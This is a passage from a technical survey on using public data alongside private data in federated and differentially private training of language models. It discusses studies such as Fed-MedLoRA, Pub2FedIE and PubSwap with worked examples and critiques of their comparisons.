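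Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, developed the scoring further for Gboard's proofreading feature. They used two small models of about 8 million parameters each. One had trained only on C4, and the other had continued from there on users' phones with ε below 10. For each synthetic sentence, let S_p be the average log-probability per word under the public model and S_f the same quantity after private training. The weight of the sentence is

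weight = 0.01 + 1.99 · s(40.64 · S_f − 30.44 · S_p − 1.59),

where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), so weights run from 0.01 to 2.

A higher public score counts against a sentence here, but in its favor in mid-training. For example, one sentence might score −3 under both models, and another −6 under the public model and −4 after private training. Adding the scores, as in mid-training, gives −6 and −10, which ranks the first sentence higher. The formula above gives the first sentence a weight of about 0.01 and the second a weight of about 2, because private training made the second one much more likely.

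The two methods are not exact opposites. LaMDA is a separate, much larger model, while the public model here is an earlier version of the private one. Subtracting the public model's score removes whatever makes a sentence easy to predict in general and leaves what the private model learned from users. The formula still gives some positive weight to the private score alone, since it equals 10.20 · S_f + 30.44 · (S_f − S_p) plus a constant.

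Zhang and colleagues fitted these weights so that weighted test results would predict how ten earlier proofreading models had performed with real users. In cross-validation, the average prediction error was 4.0 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ for equal weights, but the errors varied by about 3 × 10⁻⁵ from model to model, so ten models are too few to show that subtracting is better. A new training recipe that included the weighted data improved key measures in a live test by 2.5% to 7.2%. The recipe also added a large new set of synthetic corrections, and the live test doesn't separate the effect of those corrections from that of the weights.

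## Preparing a model on public task data before federated fine-tuning

Hospitals and banks can also train a shared language model without pooling their records. A typical group has only a few members, and each trains on servers instead of phones, so they can work with models of several billion parameters, though they normally train only an adapter. Most studies of this kind of training don't use differential privacy, so they have no privacy budget to save, but public data can still reduce the annotated records and computing time each institution must contribute.

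### Why the starting point matters

Researchers used to test most federated learning methods on models with random starting weights. *Where to Begin?* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared random weights with publicly pretrained ones on two image datasets and two text datasets (Stack Overflow posts and Reddit comments). The pretrained models learned faster and were up to 40% more accurate.

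Pretraining also reduced the harm from client drift. When each client held its own kind of data instead of a random share of all the data, accuracy dropped much less with pretrained weights. In a test on images, clients with a pretrained model could train longer between rounds without losing accuracy.

One reason is that the clients' updates agreed more. For updates u₁, …, u_n, a common measure of disagreement is

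diversity = (|u₁|² + … + |u_n|²) / |u₁ + … + u_n|².

If ten updates of length 1 all point the same way, the diversity is 0.1 and their average has length 1. If they are all perpendicular, the diversity is 1 and their average has length about 0.32, so most of each client's update is lost in averaging. In the image test, updates from random weights were almost perpendicular, while those from pretrained weights were more alike.

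Nguyen and colleagues found that some pretrained image models learned faster than randomly initialized ones despite starting with a higher loss, although existing theory links part of the benefit of pretraining to a lower starting loss. The loss landscape was less sharply curved around the pretrained weights on all four datasets, but the difference was small on Stack Overflow. They also mention a 2018 study by Zhao and colleagues in which pretraining did not reduce the harm from uneven data, but don't explain the disagreement.

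Developers now start almost every large language model project from pretrained weights. It is still unclear whether further training on public data for the task itself adds any benefit.

### Federated, pooled and single-site training

Clinical information extraction turns doctors' notes into structured data. In entity recognition, the model marks phrases that name problems, tests, drugs or treatments. In relation extraction, it links each one to details such as a dosage. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models for both tasks with a method called Fed-MedLoRA. Each site trains a LoRA adapter on its own notes and sends only the adapter, which cuts communication by 98.5% compared with sending the whole model. A variant, Fed-MedLoRA+, gives more weight to adapters that do better on validation data.

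With two sites, Fed-MedLoRA+ raised the entity F1 of Llama 3.1 8B on the hospital notes in MIMIC-III from 34.5 without fine-tuning to 85.0. Pooling both sites' notes gave 85.6. With three sites, federated training scored up to 3.7 points lower than pooling. For relations on MIMIC-III, federated training reached 86.0, compared with 64.8 for single-site training.

That last comparison is biased in favor of federated training. Li and colleagues trained one model per site, tested each on every site's notes and averaged the results, so the single-site score includes each model's results on sites it wasn't trained on. A hospital deciding whether to join would want to know how well a model trained on its own notes does on those notes.

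In May 2026, Sherpa.ai, which sells a federated learning platform, published a broader benchmark it had run on that platform. In *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Zuazua and colleagues (2026) divided four public datasets among five simulated institutions. MedQA and MedMCQA contain medical exam questions, while FPB and FiQA-SA involve judging the sentiment of financial text. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B with LoRA.

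| Dataset | One institution | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 55.4% | 68.3% | 69.6% |
| MedMCQA | 54.7% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| FPB | 69.1% | 86.3% | 87.2% |
| FiQA-SA | 65.0% | 90.2% | 91.5% |

Federated training came within three points of pooling the data on every dataset and was far better than training at one institution. But the way the researchers divided the exam questions may have made the single-institution models look worse than they would be in practice. To make the institutions differ, they varied how often the correct answer was A, B, C or D at each one, although real hospitals don't differ in this way. A model trained where B is usually right may learn to favor B, and averaging it with models from elsewhere would correct this.

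The researchers also used only one random seed, so small differences may be due to chance. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, federated training beat pooling on MedMCQA by 2.3 points, even though pooling trains on the same data without the complications of averaging.

Sending less data can reduce accuracy. The LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B required about 1.5 GB of traffic per round across the five institutions. IA3, which learns only a small set of multipliers for the model's internal signals, required 0.018 GB but lowered federated accuracy by 5 to 8 points.

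### Training the adapter on public annotations first

In these experiments, institutions start with a new adapter, which has to learn the task entirely from their private annotations. *Pub2FedIE* (Cao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested training the adapter first on annotations from six public biomedical datasets. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on Fed-MedLoRA.

| Dataset | Text | What the annotations cover |
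|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | PubMed titles and abstracts | Chemicals, diseases, and diseases that chemicals cause |
| NCBI Disease | PubMed abstracts | Diseases |
| DrugProt | PubMed titles and abstracts | Chemicals, proteins and how they interact |
| BioRED | PubMed abstracts | Several types of biomedical entities and relations |
| DDIExtraction 2013 | DrugBank entries and MEDLINE abstracts | Interactions between drugs |
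| E3C, English part | Published clinical case reports | Clinical entities, and tests with their results |

The datasets provided six entity tasks and five relation tasks. Cao and colleagues drew 16 training items for each task, mostly abstracts, and trained a single adapter on the resulting set of at most 176 items. They trained it for 2,000 updates, each using one example from each of three tasks.

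The researchers then simulated three clinical clients with notes from MIMIC-III, MTSamples (a collection of sample medical reports) and UT Physicians. Each client trained for 30 to 480 steps on eight annotated records at a time, which used 240 to 3,840 records. In most runs, the server combined the clients' adapters only once. The two models were Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Continuing the public adapter or freezing it

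With direct continuation, each client keeps training its own copy of the public adapter. Let W₀ be one of the model's fixed weight matrices, and let Cᵢ be what client i's adapter adds to it after clinical training. The combined model uses

W = W₀ + Π₁₆[(C₁ + C₂ + C₃)/3].

Each Cᵢ has rank 16, meaning it is the product of a tall matrix with 16 columns and a wide matrix with 16 rows. The average of three such matrices can have rank up to 48, so Π₁₆ compresses it back to rank 16 by keeping its 16 strongest components.

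The alternative is to freeze the public adapter, which adds P to the weights, and have client i train a separate correction Rᵢ. The combined weights are then

W = W₀ + P + Π₁₆[(R₁ + R₂ + R₃)/3].

Suppose one entry of P is 0.5 and continued training changes it to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 at the three clients. Ignoring compression, the average is 0.3. With P frozen, the clients could instead learn corrections of −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, which average to −0.2 and also bring the entry to 0.3. The model can therefore reach the same weights either way, but freezing P requires storing two adapters instead of one.

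The table shows entity F1 averaged over the three clients' test sets and nine training runs. A prediction counted as correct only if it had exactly the right phrase and category.

| Private steps per client | Qwen: no public data | Qwen: frozen | Qwen: continued | Llama: no public data | Llama: frozen | Llama: continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50.50 | 52.05 | 65.31 | 41.82 | 43.98 | 60.50 |
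| 60 | 62.84 | 64.61 | 70.66 | 55.26 | 56.70 | 65.59 |
| 120 | 71.71 | 71.42 | 74.71 | 66.85 | 68.01 | 70.85 |
| 240 | 76.26 | 76.19 | 77.50 | 72.47 | 72.98 | 74.90 |
| 480 | 78.60 | 78.60 | 79.40 | 76.27 | 76.40 | 77.39 |

At 30 steps, continuing to train the public adapter added 14.81 points for Qwen and 18.68 for Llama. Freezing it added about 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The small gain from freezing is surprising, because the public adapter had raised Qwen's F1 from 4.7 to 26.2 before any clinical training, and freezing preserves what the adapter learned.

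Cao and colleagues suggest that continuation works better because clinical examples can revise what the adapter learned from public text. Another possible reason is that a new adapter is slow to start. One of its two matrices normally begins at zero, and the other gets no gradient until that matrix changes. A continued adapter is already past this stage, while a separate correction has to go through it, like an adapter without public training. Part of the gain could therefore come from starting with an adapter that is easier to train, regardless of what it has learned about medicine.

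Preparing the adapter on an unrelated extraction task would help to separate these explanations, as would tuning the learning rate separately for each method. All the methods used the same rate for clinical training, and a higher one might help new adapters in very short runs. Some of the early progress may also come from learning the output format, because the model had to answer in a strict format and an invalid answer counted as missing every entity in the text.

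The researchers also tested a more elaborate public preparation method based on meta-learning. It simulates federated training on the public tasks by training separate corrections, averaging them, and adjusting the shared adapter so that the combined result works well on new examples. Before clinical training, this gave Qwen an F1 of 37.9, compared with 26.2 for the simpler method. After 30 private steps with direct continuation, however, the simpler method scored slightly higher, 65.3 to 64.8. Meta-learning also took 14.1 GPU-hours instead of 2.5.

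### Why the gain shrinks

By 480 steps, the gain from public preparation had fallen to 0.80 points for Qwen and 1.12 for Llama. A more cautious calculation, which treats the nine runs as three groups, gives a range for Qwen's gain that includes zero.

The head start didn't disappear, though. By rough interpolation from the table, 30 steps with public preparation matched about 75 to 85 steps without it, a saving of around 50 steps. At 240 steps, the saving was more than 100, but by then the model was improving so slowly that another 100 steps added only a point or two. Public preparation therefore mainly replaces private training that an institution would otherwise have to do, and barely raises the level the model can eventually reach.

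The researchers compared preparing the adapters with doubling the number of private training steps. After 30 private steps, prepared adapters beat unprepared ones trained for 60 by 2.47 points for Qwen and 5.24 for Llama, although the margin of error for Qwen includes zero. They also beat Fed-MedLoRA+ with 60 steps in one round, by 3.22 and 6.14 points. With more training steps, doubling the private training worked better, and prepared adapters with 120 steps scored about 1.6 points below unprepared ones with 240.

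These comparisons leave out the computation used in the public stage, which the researchers report separately. Preparing the Qwen adapter took 2.51 GPU-hours. Training all three clients for 30 steps from new adapters took less than 12 minutes, so the same GPU time would be enough for nearly 390 private steps per client. Without public data, 240 steps gave an F1 of 76.3, compared with 65.3 for public preparation followed by 30 private steps. By this estimate, eight or nine similar groups of hospitals would have to reuse the adapter before it saved computation overall.

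Initially sending the public adapter to the three clients also reduces the communication savings. One round of training exchanged 90 MiB, half as much as two rounds, but this initial transfer added 45 MiB.

Hospitals are probably shorter of annotated notes than of computing time, since even 480 steps would take each client only about an hour on the same hardware. A hospital with only 240 annotated notes therefore has the most to gain from public preparation. But the experiments increased the number of steps and the number of records together, so such a hospital might get some of the same gain without public data by training on its 240 records several times.

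Needing fewer training steps on private data could be more valuable with differential privacy, where every such step uses some of the privacy budget. Cao and colleagues leave combining their method with differential privacy to future work. They trained without clipping for privacy or adding noise, so their results don't show how much of the gain would remain with differential privacy.

### Relations and notes from another source

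For relation extraction, the researchers gave the model an entity and asked it to find related phrases and assign each phrase one of 16 labels, such as dosage, severity or negation. At 30 steps, preparing the models on public data raised F1 by 10.61 points for Qwen and 8.92 for Llama. Llama's F1 was still only 15.6, which is too low to be useful.

With more private training, the effect of public preparation on Qwen became negative. At 480 steps, it lowered average relation F1 by 0.33 points, which is within the margin of error, and F1 on MIMIC-III by 2.20. Two rounds of private training without public data also beat one round with it, by 3.27 points at 240 steps and 3.55 at 480, with the same total number of steps. The researchers didn't test two rounds with public preparation on this task, so a second round might have helped the prepared adapter just as much. They did test this for entities,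 and splitting 120 steps into two rounds made the prepared adapters slightly worse.

The relations in the public data may be less relevant to the clinical task. Most of them concern how chemicals, proteins and diseases affect one another, while the clinical labels describe details of a patient's condition or treatment. The model can learn to find related phrases from the public data, but it can learn little about which words in a note express uncertainty or the course of an illness.

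The gains also carried over to i2b2, a set of clinical notes that no client used for training. At 30 steps, entity F1 rose by 14.80 points for Qwen and 15.85 for Llama, and relation F1 rose by 16.50 points for Qwen and 8.01 for Llama. The test shows that the adapters work on notes from elsewhere, but the i2b2 annotations follow the same rules as those for the training notes. A new hospital might use different rules for what counts as a problem or where a phrase ends.

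### Public preparation compared with joining a federation

Cao and colleagues also tested each client's adapter on that client's own notes before the server combined the adapters. The Fed-MedLoRA results above lack this comparison. At 30 steps, preparing the models on public data improved these local adapters by 13.23 points for Qwen and 13.82 for Llama. Combining the adapters then added 3.56 points for Qwen and 4.06 for Llama.

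A hospital with very little private training gained three to four times as much from the public adapter as from combining its adapter with those of the other hospitals. With 120 steps, combining the adapters changed the average by only +0.18 points for Qwen and −0.67 for Llama. Without public preparation, combining them made no clear difference to the average at any of the three budgets tested.

Results differed greatly between clients, which the averages do not show. When Llama trained for 60 steps, the combined adapter was 10.96 points better than the local one on MIMIC-III but 1.45 points worse on UT Physicians. At 120 steps, the deficit on UT Physicians grew to 4.09 points. That client had almost 136,000 annotated records, compared with about 5,200 for MTSamples and 4,300 for MIMIC-III, so it needed help least. Each hospital should test the combined adapter against its own before adopting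 it. A more sophisticated way of combining the adapters is unlikely to matter much, since four methods gave averages within 0.27 points of each other.

A shared adapter may still be better for a hospital that has no annotations of its own. This simulation ran three existing datasets on the same hardware. Federation may be more useful among real hospitals, or missing participants and inconsistent annotations may make it less useful.

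### Starting from a medical model

Another way to use public data is to start from a model that someone has already specialized. The Sherpa.ai benchmark includes two medical models. Their adapter sizes suggest that one has the same design as Qwen3-8B and the other as Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares their accuracy with LoRA.

| Starting model | MedQA, one institution | MedQA, federated | MedMCQA, one institution | MedMCQA, federated |
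|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 55.4% | 68.3% | 54.7% | 71.8% |
| II-Medical-8B (medical) | 65.9% | 71.4% | 59.3% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.9% | 65.1% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| FineMedLM-o1 (medical) | 47.6% | 61.1% | 46.7% | 52.7% |

II-Medical-8B was the best model in the benchmark on both medical datasets. Its lead over Qwen3-8B on MedQA was 10.5 points when each institution trained alone and 3.1 points with federated training. This resembles the pattern in the clinical notes, where public preparation helped most when there was little private training. The lead may be inflated if the model's earlier medical training included questions from the same exams.

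FineMedLM-o1 did worse than the general Llama model in every comparison. The 18-point gap on MedMCQA may be partly a mistake, since FineMedLM-o1's score of 52.7% is identical to its reported score with IA3, and it reached 64.2% with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the fixed model at lower precision. The QLoRA score is still 4 points below Llama's with the same method. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues don't state which models the medical ones were built from or compare their training data, so it's unclear why one medical model helped and the other didn't. The general Llama model's extra training in following instructions may have made it better at answering exam questions than a model trained on more medical text but with less of that training.

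## Alternating public and private data during federated training

Some methods use public data throughout private training, sometimes in every second step. By contrast, public preparation ends before private training starts, and public mid-training interrupts it only once. The methods below aim to preserve the model's general abilities, limit the harm from privacy noise, or stop clients' models from drifting apart. Only those that aim to limit the harm from noise provide differential privacy.

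### Mixing general text into training on phones

Fine-tuning a model on new text can make it worse at the text it learned first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Popov, Kudinov and colleagues studied this problem at Samsung in *Differentially Private Distributed Learning for Language Modeling Tasks* (2017). Their keyboard model had to learn people's informal language without losing standard English. They trained it on about 30 million tokens of Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on 1.7 million tokens from Twitter, which stood in for users' messages.

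The proposed remedy, called random rehearsal, is to send each phone some general text and have it train on a mixture of that and the user's own text. People type only tens of kilobytes a month, so each phone needs to download only about that much general text. The table shows perplexities from a test on a single machine.

| Share of user text in the mixture | Wikipedia | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 100.1 | 336.0 |
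| 25% | 121.3 | 127.9 |
| 50% | 131.1 | 109.7 |
| 75% | 149.0 | 99.7 |
| 100% | 265.1 | 93.4 |

Compared with training on user text alone, training on an even mixture raised perplexity by 16 points on Twitter and lowered it by 134 on Wikipedia. Popov and colleagues also tried to avoid sending any text to the phone by training its model to stay close to the original model's predictions. With equal weight on the two goals, this method did worse than the even mixture on both datasets (147.0 and 121.7), perhaps because a model's predictions are a poor substitute for real English.

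They then ran 300 rounds of federated training with rehearsal, using ten simulated phones per round. Perplexity fell to 109.3 on Twitter and rose only to 105.5 on Wikipedia. The share of characters that users could avoid typing by accepting suggestions rose from 49.7% to 58.4% on Twitter and fell from 67.9% to 67.3% on Wikipedia. The federated model forgot much less than the model trained on one machine, possibly because changes that suit only a few phones partly cancel out when the phones' updates are averaged.

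Popov and colleagues estimated ε = 0.67 by training models on 20 pairs of user groups, where the groups in each pair differed by one user, and comparing the probabilities the models gave to ten-word texts. Despite the paper's title, the training used no clipping or noise for privacy, and they acknowledge that the figure is an empirical estimate. It also covers the release of only one ten-word text, whereas every phone in the system receives the whole model. The title of the 2018 conference version, *Distributed Fine-tuning of Language Models on Private Data*, doesn't mention differential privacy.

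Rehearsal still works on newer models. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, both in models that have only been pretrained and in those also trained to follow instructions. Some forgetting remains because a model's capacity is limited. Developers who start from someone else's model often can't get its pretraining data, so they would have to replay similar public text instead.

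### Training on the server in the same round

Phones can download a few kilobytes of general text, but not a large dataset. In *Mixed Federated Learning* (2022), Augenstein, Hard and colleagues therefore keep the shared data on the server and minimize the sum of two losses, one on the clients' data and one on the server's. The server's data can be public text or any other data the company is allowed to store centrally.

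The simplest of their three algorithms is parallel training. In each round, the server trains on its own data while the clients train on theirs, and then the server merges all the updates. This can settle on the wrong model if the two losses differ. Suppose the model has one parameter x, the clients' loss is x²/2, and the server's loss is 3(x − 1)²/2. The sum of the losses is lowest at x = 0.75, but if both sides train to their own minimum, the clients return 0, the server returns 1, and the average is 0.5 in every round.

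One-way gradient transfer corrects this. The server first sends the clients the gradient of its loss, and they add it to their own gradient at every local step. At x = 0.75, the server's gradient is −0.75 and the clients' is 0.75, so the two cancel and the model stays at the best value. In the two-way version, the server also trains, and it adds an estimate of the clients' gradient from the previous round.

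One-way transfer reuses a single server gradient for all of a client's local steps, so any error in that gradient repeats at every step. In the bounds that Augenstein and colleagues prove, noise in the server's gradient matters K times as much as in the other two algorithms, where K is the number of local steps. One-way transfer therefore suits a server that can use large batches. Parallel training is a good fit when the server's data and the clients' data are not too different.

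In experiments on language modeling and on recognizing facial attributes, mixed training was as accurate as training on all the data in one place. In a movie recommendation task, it also reduced communication by 93.9% and the clients' computation by 99.9%, because the server took over a calculation that involved a very large table. Savings that large would be rare for language models. In *Robust Federated Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Networks with Unreliable Connections*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) also have the server train on public data in every round to limit forgetting, and they adjust how much each update counts when clients lose their connection. They tested this only on image models.

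### Reshaping the noise with public data

DP-SGD adds equally strong noise in every direction, but noise does more harm in directions where the loss curves steeply. Amid, Ganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Public Data-Assisted Mirror Descent for Private Model Training*, use public data to find those directions and take smaller steps along them. When the public loss is a simple bowl with curvature matrix H, their update is

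change in parameters = −η H⁻¹ (private gradient + noise),

where η is the learning rate.

Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the noise moves the model by 1 in each. This raises the loss by about ½ · 10 · 1² + ½ · 1 · 1² = 5.5. Dividing the update by the curvature in each direction shrinks the movement in the first direction to 0.1, so the loss rises by only about 0.55. This also divides the true gradient by 10 in the first direction, but the gradient tends to be larger there, so the model still makes progress.

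Amid and colleagues prove that this can improve linear regression, but their proof has little bearing on practical training. In their main example, a model with p parameters needs about p^2.5 public examples and at least as many private ones, or about 32 million of each for 1,000 parameters. The method then makes the error caused by privacy about 32 times smaller. But with that much private data and ε = 1, this error is already about 30,000 times smaller than the rest of the error before the method reduces it, according to their formula without constants.

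The exact update takes too much computation for neural networks, so in those experiments they used an approximation:

change in parameters = −η [α (noisy private gradient) + (1 − α) (public gradient)].

This update is a weighted mixture of private and public training. It no longer rescales the noise directly, but when noise pushes the model up a steep side of the public loss, the public gradient pulls it back. Augenstein and colleagues note that the update resembles their parallel training, although they want the model to do well on both kinds of data, while Amid and colleagues want it to do well only on private data.

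The main language experiment used Stack Overflow posts with user-level privacy at ε = 8.32. Over 1,600 rounds, the weight of the public gradient rose from zero to about 5% halfway through and 19% at the end.

| Training | Next-word accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Private only | 18.52% | 116.21 |
| Public pretraining, then private | 21.20% | 85.03 |
| Public pretraining, then private with public gradients | 21.77% | 80.51 |

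Pretraining on the public posts added 2.7 points of accuracy, and continuing to use them during private training added another 0.6. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the public gradients lowered perplexity from about 206 to 199 at ε = 1.71 and from 180 to 177 at ε = 15.7. The gains from adding public data during private training are small, but both baselines had already been pretrained on the same public data, which makes the comparison fairer than in many studies.

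Two details of the comparison favor the new method. Besides tuning both methods, Amid and colleagues tried five schedules for α on Stack Overflow. They also used unrealistically good public text, creating 100 "public users" from the surplus posts of very active members, whose other posts they treated as private. A company would rarely have public text from the people whose messages it wants to protect, and using such text would undermine user-level privacy.

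### Interleaving public and private steps

*The Cost of Shuffling in Private Gradient Based Optimization* (Jiang, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument for alternating public and private data. It starts from a mismatch also present in Yu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, where the program shuffles the data but the privacy calculation assumes random sampling.

The analysis suggests that shuffling leads to higher loss than random sampling. With n examples, d parameters and privacy budget ε, the extra loss from private training is about √d/(nε) for random sampling, but the bound for shuffling is (d/(nε²))^⅔. For 10,000 examples, 100 parameters and ε = 1, these are 0.001 and 0.046, ignoring constants and logarithms.

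Public data can lessen this drawback. Jiang and colleagues compared training on public data first, training on private data first, and using both in each pass through the data. The interleaved order had the lowest error bound and beat several baselines in experiments on three tasks. But if the public data differs from the private data, some error remains no matter how long training continues.

The privacy analysis assumes that an attacker sees only the final model, so each later noisy step further hides the influence of earlier private examples. In a mixed pass, the algorithm also adds noise to the public steps, so they help hide this influence too. The developer can then use less noise for the same privacy guarantee.

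This argument doesn't apply to federated language models. It requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. It also requires the intermediate models to stay secret, but a federated server sends a new one to clients in every round. Jiang and colleagues published the work in August 2026 as *Improving the Convergence of Private Shuffled Gradient Methods with Public Data*, which still addresses convex problems.

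### Federated distillation

Public data can also keep clients' models similar to one another. In federated distillation, clients exchange predictions on shared public examples instead of model weights. *Who to Trust?* (Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical round. Each client trains on its private data, then sends the server its label probabilities for the public examples. The server averages the probabilities and sends the averages back, and every client trains its model to match them. The public examples need no labels, and clients can use different kinds of models.

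A plain average of the clients' predictions works badly when the clients have trained on different kinds of data. Suppose a public abstract is about heart disease, and only one of three hospitals treats heart patients. That hospital's model gives "cardiology" a probability of 0.9, while the other two, whose training data never included that label, give it 0.1. The average is about 0.37, so all three models, when trained on it, learn that the correct label is probably wrong.

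Kovalchuk and colleagues bound the error of the combined predictions by

B² + σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)(w₁² + … + w_M²)],

where B is the bias of the weighted average, σ² the variance of each client's errors, ρ the correlation between clients' errors, and w₁, …, w_M the clients' weights. With four equally weighted clients and no correlation, the second part is a quarter of σ². Averaging doesn't remove the bias, though, which is the problem in the hospital example. They therefore give a client less weight on examples unlike its own data. This helped most when clients' data differed greatly, and otherwise did about as well as plain averaging.

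Distillation is harder to use for models that write text, because a full prediction includes a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the predictions for a 500-token answer would contain 50 million numbers, so sending the answer itself takes much less data.

### A cycle of PubSwap

In *PubSwap* (April 2026), Nayak, Askin and colleagues do this for reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a common way to train models on mathematics and other problems with known solutions. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the better answers more likely. The specific method, GRPO, compares each answer with the others in its group:

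advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Most of the experiments used four simulated clients, eight problems per step and eight answers per problem. A round works as follows:

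1. The server sends every client the same LoRA adapter.
2. Each client takes a private step, in which its model answers eight of its own problems and learns from the results.
3. The server chooses eight public problems. Every client's model answers each of them eight times, and the clients send their answers to the server, which now has 32 answers per problem.
4. For each problem, a client with fewer than four correct answers replaces some of its wrong ones with correct ones from other clients. It then takes a training step on the resulting group.
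5. The clients repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have taken the planned number of local steps. The server then averages their adapters and starts a new round.

Suppose a client has two correct answers out of eight. To reach half, it replaces two of its six wrong answers with correct ones from other clients, leaving four correct and four wrong. Before the replacement, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Afterwards, the advantages are 1 and −1.

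A client with no correct answers can borrow up to four, which gives it something to learn from. A client with four or more keeps its own group unchanged. If no client solves the problem, there is nothing to borrow and no client learns from it.

Borrowed answers carry some risk because GRPO works best on a model's own output, and the client's model might never have written them. Nayak and colleagues also tried giving all clients the same eight answers, picked at random from the pool. This sometimes worked better with 10 or 40 local steps, but training could become unstable with 90 or 120, when the clients' models had drifted further apart. The replacement rule limits the problem by capping borrowed answers at half the group.

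The server averages the adapter's two matrices separately, which is not the same as averaging the changes they make to the model, because each change comes from multiplying the two matrices. If the matrices were single numbers, 1 and 1 at one client and −1 and −1 at another, both products would be 1, but averaging the matrices separately would give 0 and 0, whose product is 0. The baseline in these experiments also averaged the matrices separately.

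### Results on mathematics and medicine

The table compares PubSwap with ordinary federated averaging, both using GRPO. Qwen3-1.7B was tested on MATH, which contains high-school competition problems, and DeepMath, which contains harder ones. Llama 3.2 3B was tested on medical questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. Each cell gives the accuracy of federated averaging, then that of PubSwap.

| Local steps per round | MATH | DeepMath | Medicine |
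|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.9% / 77.0% | 48.9% / 51.1% | 58.7% / 57.5% |
| 40 | 75.6% / 76.7% | 52.7% / 53.0% | 58.2% / 59.4% |
| 90 | 75.5% / 76.9% | 50.4% / 53.3% | 57.9% / 58.5% |
| 120 | 75.9% / 76.6% | 50.7% / 55.8% | 56.0% / 58.1% |

PubSwap's largest gain was on DeepMath with 120 local steps, where accuracy rose from 50.7% to 55.8%. With only ten local steps, PubSwap did slightly worse on MATH and medicine, and the best MATH result came from federated averaging with ten local steps. PubSwap is meant to reduce drift between clients, and they have less time to drift apart when they average their adapters frequently. A group that can do so may not need PubSwap.

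The DeepMath test has 1,000 problems, so the choice of problems alone gives each score a margin of error of about three points. The 5.1-point gain is probably real, but most of the other differences in the table could be due to chance. The medical gain at 120 steps also depends on when training stops. It is 2.1 points using the last checkpoint from each run, but 0.4 points (57.7% versus 58.1%) using the best one.

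Results for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath provide some further support. PubSwap raised the model's accuracy by about three points with 10, 90 or 120 local steps, but lowered it by 1.1 points with 40.

### What the baseline leaves out

Federated averaging trained only on the clients' private problems, while PubSwap spent half its steps on public ones. Both methods took 360 steps on the mathematics problems. But the researchers gave each client a different mix of topics, while the public problems were meant to represent the whole range and came from the same datasets as the test problems. A client with little geometry of its own could therefore train on the public geometry problems, which might raise its accuracy even without any borrowed answers.

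To separate these effects, the researchers could have let clients train on the public problems using only their own answers. They could also have trained the model on the public problems before federated training, as in public preparation. Without such comparisons, it's unclear how much of the gain comes from sharing answers.

On DeepMath with 90 local steps, accuracy was 50.4% for federated averaging, 53.3% with a public step every second step, 54.3% with one every fourth and 53.4% with one every eighth. A few public steps therefore seem to be enough in this setting. With 120 local steps, a public step every second step did best, by about three points. Because public steps provide both new problems and borrowed answers, varying their number doesn't show which of the two accounts for the gain.

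One result also casts doubt on drift as the main explanation. When Nayak and colleagues made the clients' topics more uneven, federated averaging with 120 local steps scored 51.3%, slightly higher than the 50.7% it scored with the more even split. If uneven topics were the main reason for its low accuracy, it should have done worse. PubSwap still did better in this test, at 54.9%. FedProx, a standard method that limits drift by penalizing large changes to the weights, didn't help on DeepMath at 120 steps, scoring 47.7% with the original split.

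PubSwap also requires more coordination than the number of averaging rounds suggests. With 120 local steps per round, the clients average their adapters three times in 360 steps, but they exchange answers 180 times. The answers are much smaller than the adapters, but every client has to be online and finish generating its answers before the others can continue. This would be workable for hospitals with permanent servers but probably not for phones.

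### What answers to public questions can reveal

Nayak and colleagues say that sharing these answers does "not introduce additional privacy concerns". The questions are public, but the answers come from models that have just trained on private data, and PubSwap does not use differential privacy in training.

Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025), in *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, show that a server can follow the rules and still learn about clients' private data from the predictions they send. In one attack, the server averages a client's predictions over a balanced set of public examples to estimate how common each label is in the client's private data. This works because models tend to give higher probabilities to labels that were common in their training data. For example, an image model trained on many cats and trucks gave pictures of horses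 an average probability of 0.57 for "horse", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.07 for "truck".

Two attacks worked in tests on three federated distillation systems. One estimated label frequencies much better than guessing, and the other, a membership inference attack, identified a substantial share of training examples with few false alarms. The attacks were generally more successful when clients had a fairly even mix of labels.

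PubSwap carries the same basic risk, because its server also chooses the public questions and sees each client's answers. The attacks can't be applied to it directly, because they use a score for every possible label, and PubSwap clients send only eight written answers per question. The server could still see which topics a client's model handles well and guess what the client's private data is about. Unlike label scores, written answers might also repeat a phrase the model memorized from a patient's record. Nayak and colleagues tested for neither kind of leak, so the size of the risk is unknown.

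In PubSwap as described, the answers may add little to what the server can already learn, because it receives every client's adapter and can run each client's model on any question. Other clients would normally receive only the averaged adapter, but PubSwap also gives them some of the individual answers.

The answers would matter more if the hospitals used secure aggregation to hide their individual adapters, because the server would still need to read each hospital's answers to check and redistribute them. Adding noise to the combined adapter wouldn't protect the answers, because the hospitals write them before the server combines anything. Shi and colleagues' findings are therefore a reason to protect the private training steps. If every hospital used DP-SGD for those steps, its answers to public questions would be post-processing and would use no additional privacy budget.

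## What the privacy guarantee covers and what the tests can show

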